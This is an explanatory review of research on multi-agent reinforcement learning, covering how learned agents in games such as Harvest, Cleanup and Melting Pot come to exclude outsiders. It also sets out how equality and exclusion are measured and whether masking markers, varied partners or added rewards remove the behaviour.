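# Can masked identities, varied training partners or prosocial rewards stop learned agents from excluding outsiders?

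## What is exclusionary coordination, and what would count as removing it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared game, so the reward each one gets for an action depends on what the others do. Researchers often use small grid worlds in which the agents harvest a common resource, usually apples. Agents in these worlds have learned to conserve the resource, to deplete it, and to drive one another away from it.

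Exclusionary coordination occurs when two or more agents act in ways that fit together and keep others from a resource or what it yields. The agents that share in the benefit are the insiders, and those they keep out are the outsiders. The behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists it among the possible downsides of making machines better at cooperating, since greater skill helps the agents that cooperate and may harm those outside the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses the related problem of collusion, which generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and warns that the idea of intent to collude may be hard to apply to simple learning systems. Exclusionary coordination requires neither secrecy nor intent. An observer can establish it from what the agents do and who ends up with less.

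### How agents learn side by side

Formally, the agents play a partially observable Markov game. The game has a state (where each agent stands, which apples have grown, who is out of play), and no agent sees all of it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives each agent a view of 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and a choice of eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and firing a beam. An agent's policy, written π(a | o), is the learned rule that sets the probability of each action a given an observation o. At each step, all the agents act at once, the state changes, partly by chance, and each agent receives its own reward.

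Training pushes each policy towards a larger sum of that agent's future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Perolat and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 by default, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. An agent's discounted sum includes only its own rewards. If an agent learns to drive off a rival, it does so because it gets apples it would otherwise have lost.

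The simplest arrangement is independent learning, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent treats its co-players as part of the environment. When a co-player learns something new, the agent observes only a change in how that environment behaves, and doesn't reason about what the co-player is learning. Agents can therefore coordinate without an agreement or any means of reaching one. For example, one agent learns that the left door of an orchard is worth guarding when the right one is guarded, and its partner learns that the right door is worth guarding when the left one is.

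Leibo and colleagues also argue that cooperation is a property of policies, not of single actions, and the same holds for exclusion. A single shot from the beam may be random, but a policy is exclusionary if it fires whenever a stranger comes near the apples and seldom otherwise. Because these properties come in degrees, Leibo and colleagues classified their policies as cooperative or defecting by setting thresholds on how often an agent fired. Any count of "excluding" policies also depends on a threshold that somebody chose.

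### Harvest and Cleanup

Much of the evidence on sharing comes from two games. In Harvest, also known as the commons game, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. An apple may regrow on an empty site at any step, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. In Perolat and colleagues' version, the probability is zero with no apples nearby, 1% with one or two, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. If the neighbouring apples remain, an apple taken from a full patch grows back after about ten steps on average, and one taken from a thin patch, with only one or two apples nearby, after about a hundred. If the agents pick a patch clean, it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the game resets.

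An agent alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until near the end of the episode, because leaving it keeps the patch alive. When other agents are present, one of them may take the apple instead. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), who included the game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a suite of more than 50 multi-agent games with over 250 test scenarios, argue that this leads to a tragedy of the commons, since each agent gains by taking the apple even though all of them would be better off if everyone left it.

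The published versions of Harvest differ in ways that matter for exclusion. With a single apple nearby, the chance of regrowth per step is 1% in Perolat and colleagues' version, 0.1% in Melting Pot, and 0.5% in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). The beams also differ. Perolat and colleagues used a time-out beam, which removes its target from the game for 25 steps and has no direct effect on anyone's reward; the shooter loses only the time it spends aiming. Hughes and colleagues used a fine, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's but leaves the target in the orchard. A result about one beam may therefore not hold for the other.

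Cleanup adds the work of clearing waste from the water that supplies the apple field. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water's surface. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and beyond a certain level none grow at all. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and works only at short range, so the cleaner has to leave the orchard while the others pick the apples that its work made possible. Five agents play in the version of Hughes and colleagues and seven in Melting Pot, where two cleaners at a time give the best growth. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) still uses the game as one of its six tests.

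Hughes and colleagues showed by experiment that both games are dilemmas. They forced some agents to cooperate and others to defect, for instance by taking away an agent's ability to clean, and compared average earnings as the number of cooperators changed. For a game to count as a dilemma, agents had to earn more when all cooperated than when all defected, and more than a lone cooperator earned among defectors. A defector also had to earn more than a cooperator when few others cooperated, when many did, or both.

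That analysis does not account for outsiders, however. It classifies policies as either cooperative or not, but members of a coalition can harvest with perfect restraint among themselves while shutting everyone else out. Cooperation and exclusion can therefore rise together in either game. In Harvest, outsiders would lose access to the ground where apples grow. In Cleanup, they might keep access to the dirty water but lose access to the orchard, so they would clean the water while insiders ate the apples.

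### A guard, a preference and a coalition

A single agent can guard a territory without help, and the result looks much like exclusion by a coalition. In the Melting Pot map Commons Harvest: Closed, apples grow in rooms that one player can defend. Whoever holds a room need not worry that someone else will take the last apple, so restraint becomes worthwhile, but the agents outside get too few apples. Agapiou and colleagues describe this as converting one hard multi-agent problem into several easier single-agent ones. Perolat and colleagues had already seen a lone guard of this kind in their commons experiments.

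A related map, Commons Harvest: Partnership, changes the number of guards. Two of the seven players begin inside the apple-growing region, which has two entrances. When the beam removes a player, that player reappears outside and can return only through a narrow corridor, where a player inside can easily hit it again. Guarding the left entrance achieves little while the right one is open, so each guard's effort is useful only because the other is also guarding. This is what "fit together" means in the definition of exclusionary coordination. A simple check is to replace one guard with a player that does nothing and see whether the other still keeps anyone out.

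Protecting the apples is sometimes a good reason to keep a player away. In one Partnership scenario, the visitors over-harvest whenever they get in, so admitting them would ruin the patch for everybody. In another, the visitors harvest with restraint, but Agapiou and colleagues note that the residents still do better by excluding them. The second scenario is a clearer case for studying exclusion because protecting the apples cannot explain why the residents keep the visitors out.

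Agents can choose partners by appearance without excluding anyone. A marker is a visible feature, such as a colour or a label, that can distinguish agents or groups but has no effect on the game itself. In Melting Pot's Boat Race, six players cross a river to reach apples, and they pair up before each race because nobody can row a boat alone. An agent that lined up only beside players of its own colour would be choosing by marker, while one that avoided players it had seen shirk would be choosing by conduct. Six players make three pairs, so if there are enough boats, everyone can cross even when agents strictly prefer their own colour. The preference becomes exclusion only when there are too few places and the same agents repeatedly miss out.

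The guards in the Partnership map don't need a marker. They form a pair because both started the episode inside. So agents can prefer a colour without excluding anyone, or exclude everyone else regardless of colour. A remedy aimed at markers cannot help in the second case.

Melting Pot's main score would not show any of this. It is the average return of the agents under test, where an agent's return is its total reward over an episode. Agapiou and colleagues point out that such an average is insensitive to how rewards are distributed among the players. Agents that took turns in the defensible rooms could earn just as much in total with far less inequality, but Agapiou and colleagues report that they have never seen agents discover turn-taking spontaneously.

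### Six agents and two numbers

Suppose that six agents play Harvest, three with a red marker and three with a blue one. The red agents hold the orchard together, and at the end of the episode each of them has earned 10 while each blue agent has earned 2. Perolat and colleagues measure equality with a score built on the Gini coefficient, a standard statistic of income inequality, and Hughes and colleagues use the same one:

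E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N is the number of agents. The score is 1 when all agents earn the same return and falls to 1/N when one agent earns everything. In the example, 18 of the 36 ordered pairs match a red agent with a blue one. The returns in each of those pairs differ by 8, so the differences sum to 144. The total return is 36, so the denominator is 2 × 6 × 36, or 432. The score is therefore 1 − 144/432, or about 0.67.

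The exclusion gap is the insiders' average return minus the outsiders' average return. Here it is 10 − 2 = 8.

If the same six returns are distributed differently, so that two red agents and one blue agent earn 10 and the other three earn 2, the equality score is still 0.67, because its formula does not include colour. But the difference between the red and blue averages shrinks to 7.33 − 4.67, or 2.67. If colour does not affect success, this difference will favour red in some episodes and blue in others and average out at zero, while the equality score stays at 0.67 in every episode. The equality score cannot show whether low earners tend to share a colour, so it cannot detect group exclusion on its own.

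Other measures draw the same distinction. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) uses inequality measures that split into a part between groups and a part within them. Variance also splits this way. It is 16 in both versions of the example, but all of it lies between red and blue in the first version and only about 1.8 does in the second. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) defines "team fairness" as zero mutual information between reward and a sensitive variable, which means that knowing the variable doesn't help in guessing the reward. In the first version, colour determines the reward, and the mutual information is one bit. In the second it is about 0.08 of a bit. Mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't show which group profits, whereas the exclusion gap does and is measured in apples. Researchers still use Gini coefficients.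 *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) reports one of about 0.65 when players receive resources in proportion to what they contribute, which summarises how unequal the outcome is but doesn't show who bears the inequality.

The exclusion gap can mislead unless the experimenter decides who belongs to each group before looking at the returns, since anyone who calls the top earners insiders afterwards will always find a gap. A single episode is also poor evidence. There are 20 ways to pick three high earners out of six agents, so the three reds would get all the high returns by chance in one episode out of 20, on average.

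An exclusion gap can also appear when no agent excludes another. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure called demographic parity, under which agents that differ only in a sensitive attribute should have the same expected reward. In the paper's game, which is related to Harvest, agents with the attribute also move more slowly. Their slowness alone could produce the whole difference in reward, so the attribute is not strictly a marker.

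Finally, the gap can close because insiders lose rather than because outsiders gain. If the three red agents dropped from 10 apples to 2, the gap would be zero and the equality score would be 1, but the blue agents would have gained no apples. The outsiders' own return should therefore be reported alongside the gap. For Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues recommend a similar secondary measure, the average return of the background players whom the tested agents join, as a sign of harm to bystanders.

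### When the gap closes

Researchers can try three broad remedies. Masking removes the markers from what the agents observe. A variant, shuffling, reassigns the markers at random, for example in every episode, so that they have no predictive value. Training with varied partners exposes each agent to many different co-players, in the hope that it will not settle into habits that work only within a familiar group. Added rewards change the total that training maximises. They can use inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning less or more than others, or a social value orientation, which is a preference for a certain balance between the agent's own reward and others' rewards.

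If one of these remedies changes the six agents' returns from 10 for insiders and 2 for outsiders to 6 for everyone, the gap closes and the outsiders are better off. This result has at least three possible explanations, and the remedy's prospects depend heavily on which one is correct.

If exclusion stops, the remedy may have worked in one of three ways. It may have blocked exclusion, because the red agents can no longer tell who is blue or have no beam to fire, though their policy may be as ready to exclude as before. It may have removed the incentive, so that the agents still have the information and the means but a penalty cancels what they would gain. Or it may have changed the policy itself, so that the agents leave outsiders alone even when information, means and opportunity are all restored. The first two effects last only as long as the block or penalty stays in place. Either may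 be enough for a designer who controls the game permanently, but if the agents will later move into other settings, only a change in the policy is of much use. Six returns of 6 could result from any of the three.

The first test is to restore what the remedy removed. The experimenter holds the policy fixed, brings back the markers and the beam, and starts an episode with the former insiders beside the apples and the former outsiders approaching. The apples should be scarce, because a test with plentiful apples might miss the behaviour. Leibo and colleagues found that agents in a two-player apple game learned to fire more where apples grew back slowly. If exclusion reappears at once, the remedy had only blocked it.

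*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) offers a recent model for such tests, although its agents are language models that read their group's history as text and do not learn from rewards. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divide points for ten rounds. Each agent then makes one-off decisions under matched conditions that differ in one respect: whether group labels are visible, whether the agent's own label is reissued, or whether the other agents keep their old names or get new aliases. Many of the models still showed favouritism when the labels were hidden, and the alias condition showed that this was because the agents recognised individuals by name. A masking experiment that removes colour but leaves another way to tell agents apart can fail for the same reason.

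Chen also found that one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after live play, but responded strongly when given a scripted history in which the groups were polarised. Its even-handedness depended on the history it had seen, and only a test that changed that history could reveal this. An even split after live play is therefore not enough to show that a model will be even-handed in other conditions.

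The marker-swap test checks whether a policy responds to the marker. The experimenter replays one situation twice, with the same positions and apples, and swaps only the colours. If the agent fires at the blue newcomer and lets the red one pass, the policy is using the marker. La Malfa and colleagues define a related standard, counterfactual fairness, under which expected rewards should stay the same when the sensitive attribute is swapped between agents. They compare rewards over a whole game, whereas a marker swap at a single moment is more direct because it isolates one decision before its consequences accumulate. A policy that passes can still be harmful. The two guards on the Partnership map, for example, would pass every marker swap because they fire at anyone who comes through the door.

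Testing agents with held-out partners, co-players they never met in training, helps with that gap in the evidence. Insiders that learned together may treat each other well because they have adapted to each other, yet exploit any stranger. Melting Pot tests agents in such encounters, placing them either in the majority, with a few strangers visiting, or in the minority, as visitors to a population with settled habits. The scenarios with visiting strangers matter most for studying exclusion, and the key measure is what the strangers earn. The suite's main score, the average reward of the agents under test, could mislead here because it rises when residents shut out a harmless visitor.

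Added rewards call for a different test, in which the experimenter removes the extra reward and lets training continue. Both steps are necessary, as some of Melting Pot's background players illustrate. Agapiou and colleagues trained some of these bots with a penalty for using the beam, and others with a penalty for crossing the middle of the apple-growing region. The test scenarios don't include the penalties, but the bots still behave as though they were in force, because they are no longer learning. An agent that stays peaceful under those conditions may have a settled policy, or it may not have had the chance to find out that exclusion increases its reward again.

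If keeping outsiders away brings more apples and nothing offsets the gain, a learner that maximises its own reward will probably rediscover exclusion with enough further training. It would be unreasonable to expect any remedy to prevent that forever. A fairer test is how fast exclusion returns compared with agents that start from nothing. The commons game of Perolat and colleagues gives a rough baseline. Agents there at first learned not to use the beam, and conflict broke out only after about 1,500 episodes, once apples had become scarce. If treated agents went back to firing within 50 episodes of the same game, the old policy had survived in some form that was easy to recover. If they took as long as beginners, they had lost the habit without gaining any resistance to it. Only a markedly slower return would suggest that the training had given them some resistance to exclusion.

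The same comparison also resolves a case that the first test leaves open. Agents masked since their first episode never learned to connect colour with anything, so they will ignore restored markers at first whatever their inclinations, and only further training can show how quickly they come to use them. The comparison is valid only if the training conditions match. The agents of Perolat and colleagues began by acting entirely at random and ended with about one random action in ten. Treated agents that resume training at the lower rate try the beam less often than beginners, and may return to exclusion late for that reason alone.

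## Can agents exclude others when everyone looks alike?

Agents can learn to exclude others even when their co-players all look alike. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents independently in the commons game, the original form of Harvest, and found that they learned to drive one another off. Each agent saw itself as blue and all the others as red, so it could find itself on the map but could not use colour to sort the others into groups or recognise a rival it had met before. Perolat and colleagues describe a small network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, that chooses an action from the current view, and they mention no memory. An agent therefore had no evident way to keep track of a particular rival.

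### Plenty, depletion and conflict

The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes on an open map. The agents wandered at random at first and gradually learned to head for the denser patches. They also learned that firing the beam brought no reward, and soon stopped doing it.

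From about episode 900, the agents were so good at harvesting that they picked apples faster than the apples could regrow. At the worst point, the map was bare by about halfway through each episode. The agents were now collecting less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they acted at random.

Recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned to hit rivals with the beam and take apples the rivals would otherwise have eaten. They first did this when apples were very scarce, then at increasing levels of abundance. The total harvest still rose to slightly above its original level, and the apples lasted through the whole episode. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to some agents being out of play at any moment, which let the rest harvest with less danger of stripping the map. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) supports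 that explanation. In its version of the game, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs, while larger groups had an incentive to over-harvest.

The recovery also depends on how the agents learn. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reproduced the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-learning. Agents trained with PPO, a now more widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, did not solve the problem in any of the settings tried.

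### Holding a territory

An agent hit on the open map returns after 25 steps and can fire back, so this kind of conflict need not produce lasting insiders and outsiders. To test whether an agent would defend a territory, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve, so the others could not fire back. That agent learned to use this advantage to occupy part of the map and keep the others out. It covered a smaller area than they did but collected more apples, because it harvested its territory with restraint while the other eleven stripped the rest of the map.

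In a further experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and the maps differed in how easily an agent could close off a region. Three maps had the same apples in the same places. One had a single entrance to each walled region, another had three entrances to each, and the third had no interior walls. A fourth map also had single entrances, but its apples were closer together in one corner, so they grew back faster there. Inequality was greater on the maps where agents could shut one another out more easily.

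Perolat and colleagues also checked whether the same agent stayed ahead. They picked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its reward after that. On the maps with three entrances or no walls, the early leader lost its advantage. With single entrances and equal regions, it stayed ahead for a time before the others caught up. Where one region was richer, the others never caught up. All twelve agents had the same abilities and looked the same to one another, so the winner was ahead because it had learned to close off a region before the others did.

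### What a ban on the beam costs

Removing the beam is an obvious remedy. When Perolat and colleagues did so on the open map, the agents frequently used up the apples before the episode ended. Their sustainability score, the average time at which agents collect apples, was considerably lower than with the beam.

They also measured how firing affects the number of apples agents collect. They formed groups of twelve from policies that fire and policies that don't, both from late in training, and varied the proportions. An agent always did better with a policy that fired, whatever the others did, so self-interest leads to all twelve firing. But the average number of apples per agent was highest when five agents fired and seven did not.

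This does not make exclusion fair, since the five agents that fired the beam earned more than the seven that did not. Harvesting can also be restrained without the beam. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* trained a reward model that assigns a lower value to eating an apple when few others are left nearby, which discourages over-harvesting directly. But if a designer bans exclusion in a game like this one without adding another restraint, the orchard may soon have no apples left for anyone, including the outsiders.

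In all of these cases, agents excluded others individually. Each fired for its own benefit, and a guard at a single entrance needed no help. Exclusion by a coalition seems to have been much harder to learn. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) explains that the designers knew from preliminary work that agents of the time rarely learned to trust a partner as the two-guard Partnership map requires. To get reliable partners for their tests, they relied on the training penalty for crossing the middle, which in effect made each half a private room with one door. The guards in those tests are therefore evidence of what a coalition would look like, but not evidence that unaided learners would form one.

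### Groups without group markers

The members of a coalition need some way to choose one another. *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code* (Gray, Rand and colleagues, 2014) showed by simulation that agents can do this in a population with no group differences. Its agents follow fixed rules and do not learn from rewards.

The model stores a closeness C between 0 and 1 for every pair of agents, starting at 0.5. The program repeatedly draws a pair at random, and the two agents meet with probability C. If they meet, they play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Each agent cooperates with probability C. Both score 1 if they both cooperate and -1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator scores -3.

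The result then changes how close the two agents are. Gray and colleagues call this reciprocity, and a number r sets its strength:

after mutual cooperation: C becomes 1 − (1 − C)/r

after mutual defection: C becomes C/r

If only one of them cooperates, C stays the same. Chance outcomes early on tend to repeat. Suppose that r is 3 and two strangers start with C at 0.5. If both happen to cooperate, C rises to 0.83. They will then meet five times out of six when drawn, and 69% of those meetings will end in mutual cooperation. If both happen to defect, C falls to 0.17. They will then meet one time in six when drawn, and 69% of those meetings will end in mutual defection.

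Reciprocity alone shapes only how two agents treat each other. Groups also require transitivity, which means that agents come to share their partners' opinions of others. After two agents cooperate, they compare their closeness to every third agent, and the one with the weaker opinion, nearer to 0.5, adjusts it by a factor t. For example, if one partner's closeness to a third agent is 0.62 and the other's is 0.10, the first partner lowers its value to 0.31 when t is 2.

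With 50 agents, distinct groups formed in every simulation in which r and t were both above 1. The average payoff was 0 without reciprocity, 0.24 with reciprocity alone, and 0.47 with both. Identical settings could lead to one large group, a couple of groups of similar size, or mostly isolated individuals. Agents that were more willing to cooperate with everyone formed a single large group, and very suspicious ones stayed alone. So the mechanism doesn't always create outsiders. When it does, they lose only the cooperation of the group's members, because the model has no territory or food stock to exclude them from.

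Gray and colleagues call their agents "identity-blind", meaning blind to group identity, but the model assumes that every agent can recognise every other individual. With 50 agents, there are 1,225 separate closeness values, and agent 4 can treat agent 5 differently from agent 6 only if it can tell them apart. When two partners compare their opinions of a third agent, they must also have the same agent in mind. If all co-players were indistinguishable, an agent could have only one attitude towards all of them, and the population would have no basis for dividing into groups. The model has no group labels to mask, but masking individual identities would remove the recognition that its mechanism depends on.

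*Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* (2012) describes a similar split that arises from reputation. Players judge one another good or bad by how they treat others, and under certain norms they divide into two groups that cooperate internally but not with each other. If a player defects against a member of one group, that group judges it bad and the other judges it good. These reputations also belong to individuals, so players must be able to recognize one another.

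Some recent work on language-model agents uses the word "tribe" more loosely. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, let agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource, and found three types: aggressive (27.3%), conservative (24.7%) and opportunistic (48.1%). *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) also reports tribes, among seven small language models that had no information about how many others were competing with them. Agents that request more often may well crowd out the rest, but agents that share a habit form a coalition only if their actions depend on one another.

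### Pecking orders

Learned agents can also use individual recognition. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained populations of six agents in a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the agents are paired at random, and each chooses hawk, which claims the contested reward, or dove, which yields. A hawk facing a dove earns 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves earn nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each.

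The agents settled into stable hierarchies. In each pair, one agent learned to play hawk and the other to play dove, because a subordinate that also plays hawk loses 10 instead of 2. In a strict ranking, the top agent earns 5 in every game and the bottom agent loses 2. An agent's rank did not depend on any trait of the agent, since 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies and the most common one appeared only three times.

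In the game Rachum and colleagues define, each agent has an index from 0 to 5, and a player observes only its opponent's index. The index has no effect on the payoffs, so it serves only as a marker, and it identifies an individual rather than a group. Rachum and colleagues tested its role by replacing it with a random number some of the time. They trained ten new populations at each of eleven levels of noise, from none to complete. The less reliably the agents could identify their opponents, the weaker the dominance relationships became. This is direct evidence that masking individuals hinders a hierarchy from forming. Because the noise was present from the start of training, the experiment doesn't show whether masking would dissolve an existing hierarchy, or what would happen if the true indices were restored.

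Hiding the numbers would not guarantee equal returns either. An agent that cannot identify its opponent should play hawk if fewer than 5 in 13 of its opponents (about 38%) do, and dove otherwise. Suppose that two of the six agents always play hawk and the other four always play dove. Each hawk meets the other hawk in 20% of its games, and each dove meets a hawk in 40%, so no agent can do better by changing alone. The hawks average 2 per game and the doves −0.8. This is a calculation from the payoffs, not a result of the experiment, but it shows how unequal returns could persist without recognition because each agent has settled into its own habit.

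The hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. Rachum and colleagues placed a few trained agents among untrained newcomers and let the newcomers learn. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers ran in the same direction as in the original population, compared with 50% expected by chance. A newcomer with a low-ranked agent's number tended to end up with that agent's rank.

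Partnerships can also be tied to particular individuals. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents perceived each co-player in a separate observation channel and learned to trade in pairs around a campfire. When the experimenters kept an agent's usual partner away, some agents traded almost as much with a member of the other pair, but many didn't trade. An outsider looking for a trading partner would in effect be excluded, even if the agents had merely never learned to deal with anyone else.

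### What exclusion depends on

Whether masking can stop an agent from excluding others depends on what the agent has to observe to do so. The territorial agents in the commons game relied on location. An agent guarding an entrance needs to see that someone is coming, but not who it is, so masking cannot stop it unless it makes the other agents invisible. Territorial behaviour is also not limited to small grid-world learners or to times of scarcity. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports territoriality among language-model agents, highest when food was abundant, although its figures count kinds of behaviour and do not measure who went without food.

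Masking identities most directly affects exclusion that depends on a group marker. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), language-model agents formed factions along visible labels, even when the labels were false. When the labels were hidden, the factions fell to near chance level.

When agents exclude particular individuals, masking can work only if it removes every cue that identifies them. Chicken Coop had only one such cue, and random numbers were enough to make it useless. In a richer game, even if a co-player's colour or name were removed, an agent with memory might recognise it by its starting position, usual route or way of moving.

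Agents can also respond to what a co-player has just done, whoever it is. In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game that Agapiou and colleagues include in their suite, a player takes on the colour of the berries it last planted. Masking could remove that colour, but the others could still watch the planting. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes bots in a hawk-and-dove game that learned, with no special reward for it, to seek out co-players they saw collecting dove resources and play hawk against them. Other bots in the same game play dove until someone exploits them, then retaliate against every later partner, including those that did nothing wrong. Neither kind of bot needs to recognise individuals, so an experimenter would have to hide the actions themselves to prevent these reactions.

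## How do agents learn to judge others by appearance, and can they unlearn it?

An agent often has to choose a partner before seeing how that partner behaves, when appearance may be the only information it has. If choosing partners of one colour has led to rewards before, the agent may learn to approach that colour and pass over the rest. When there are too few places for everyone, this preference can determine who is left out.

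Two studies by overlapping groups of Google DeepMind researchers, released on the same day in June 2025, examine different origins of the preference. In the first, colour was unrelated to how a partner behaved, and agents differed only in how often they had met each colour. In the second, colour predicted a partner's behaviour during training and then stopped predicting it.

### A preference that comes from familiarity

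Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained eight red agents and eight blue ones in a foraging game. The agents collect red, green or blue resources, and an agent can then fire a short-range beam at another to start an interaction. The reward is proportional to the dot product of the two agents' inventories, calculated by multiplying their holdings of each resource and adding the results. If an agent with three green items meets one with two green and one red, the product is 6. If the other agent has only three red items, the product is 0. Agents therefore do best when they collect the same resource as their partners. The colour of an agent's body does not affect the reward.

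Each episode had eight agents. In some episodes, all eight had the same colour. In the others, the ratio of colours depended on the condition. Köster and colleagues used five conditions, from 8:0, where red and blue never met, to 4:4. In the standard 6:2 condition, agents spent about half their episodes in each kind of group, so roughly 21% of an agent's co-players had the other colour. With the same split of episodes, the figure for 4:4 is only about 29%, so even in the most mixed condition agents had much more experience of their own colour.

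To measure the bias, Köster and colleagues regularly took a copy of an agent that could no longer learn and placed it in a small area with one red and one blue agent. Those two could not move, and their positions changed at random. They recorded which one the copy chose to interact with. The bias score runs from 0 for an agent with no preference, which would choose its own colour half the time, to 0.5 for one that always chooses its own colour.

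Red agents came to prefer red partners and blue agents came to prefer blue ones. The bias was greatest when the two colours never met and fell as they met more often. Köster and colleagues' test statistic for the effect of contact (F = 600.3, with 4 and 50 degrees of freedom) implies that contact accounts for about 98% of the variation in bias, after setting aside differences between red and blue agents. That figure probably overstates how predictable the effect is, because the agents compared within a condition had trained together and were not independent. However, the researchers ran the 6:2 condition five times in all, and across those runs agents interacted with their own colour more than they would have under random mixing.

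Köster and colleagues reran the experiment with a single type of resource in each episode, so that the groups could not develop separate collecting habits. If red agents had settled on collecting green items and blue agents on collecting red ones, each would have earned more with its own colour, and the preference would have been sensible. They conclude that unequal experience is enough to produce the bias. An agent learns sooner that approaching a familiar colour brings a reward, and it favours that colour until it has learned the same about the other.

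### How contact wears the preference away

In every condition where the two colours met, the bias declined during training. Agents still met their own colour far more often, so the bias did not simply mirror the mix of partners. This fits the familiarity explanation, because both colours were equally rewarding and a learner with enough experience of each eventually learns this, even if it gathers evidence about one more slowly. But Köster and colleagues found that agents took longer to unlearn the bias than to acquire it.

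Being rewarded for interacting with outsiders changed the agents' preferences, but only seeing them did not. In one version of the game, a wall kept the colours apart while letting them see each other, and the bias stayed very high. In another, seven of the map's eight cells each started with one red agent and one blue agent, so an agent there usually had to interact with the other colour or with nobody. The bias disappeared in every condition except 8:0.

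This is a serious problem for using contact to remedy exclusion. Köster and colleagues point out that their agents could never permanently avoid or exclude one another, and that interactions with either colour remained equally rewarding. They call these conditions ideal for eliminating the bias. Two guards who drive off every newcomer at an orchard's entrances are closer to the version with the wall, because they see outsiders all the time but never learn what sharing the apples with them would bring.

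An agent's experience also depends on the preferences of those around it. Köster and colleagues trained some agents only in evenly mixed episodes, then placed four of them with four agents from the 6:2 condition. The evenly trained agents interacted more with their own colour, because the biased agents were also choosing partners. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) programmed a group bias into some agents in a simulated population, rather than letting them learn it, and found that the collective outcome depended on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it (*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*). Retraining a few agents may therefore achieve little if the rest of the population still sorts by colour.

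Agents also generalised from one bad partner to a whole group. Köster and colleagues gave every agent a single distinctive pixel and chose one agent of each colour whose interactions froze both parties for longer. The colours were mixed 7:1, so contact with the other colour was rare. When the extra delay was long, agents learned to avoid the high-delay individual in both groups. When it was short, they avoided neither. At intermediate delays, they were better at identifying the high-delay individual among their own colour than among the other. Across 13 runs, the size of this gap correlated with the overall colour bias (r = 0.63), and the correlation was similar when the pixel was harder to see. The correlation doesn't establish which came first, but it is consistent with agents treating an unfamiliar group as a single type and avoiding all its members because of one member's delay.

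The bias was also smaller when Köster and colleagues replaced red and blue with two shades of purple, and it shrank further as the shades became more alike. Masking goes further by making the groups look identical.

### When colour predicts conduct

In these experiments, an agent that preferred its own colour was mistaken about its partners, but a preference can also start from a real correlation. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone who lacks relevant information about an individual relies on a visible feature that has correlated with it in the past. For example, an employer might judge applicants by their group because past workers from that group did well. Economists distinguish this from a taste for discrimination, which is a dislike of the group itself.

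*Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues, 2025) tests for statistical discrimination in Boat Race, a game in which six players pair up to row across a river. Each episode has eight races. In a boat, a player can paddle, which works well if its partner paddles too, or flail, which is safe but slow. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gains nothing by not cooperating.

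Every player is purple or teal and has a badge, a two-by-two pixel pattern that identifies it for one episode. The researchers trained one learner at a time among bots that either always paddled or always flailed. Half the bots were purple and half paddled, but the researchers could vary the correlation between colour and rowing from one community to another, from almost none to a perfect match in which, for example, every purple bot paddled and every teal one flailed. In each episode, the learner played with five bots drawn at random from the community.

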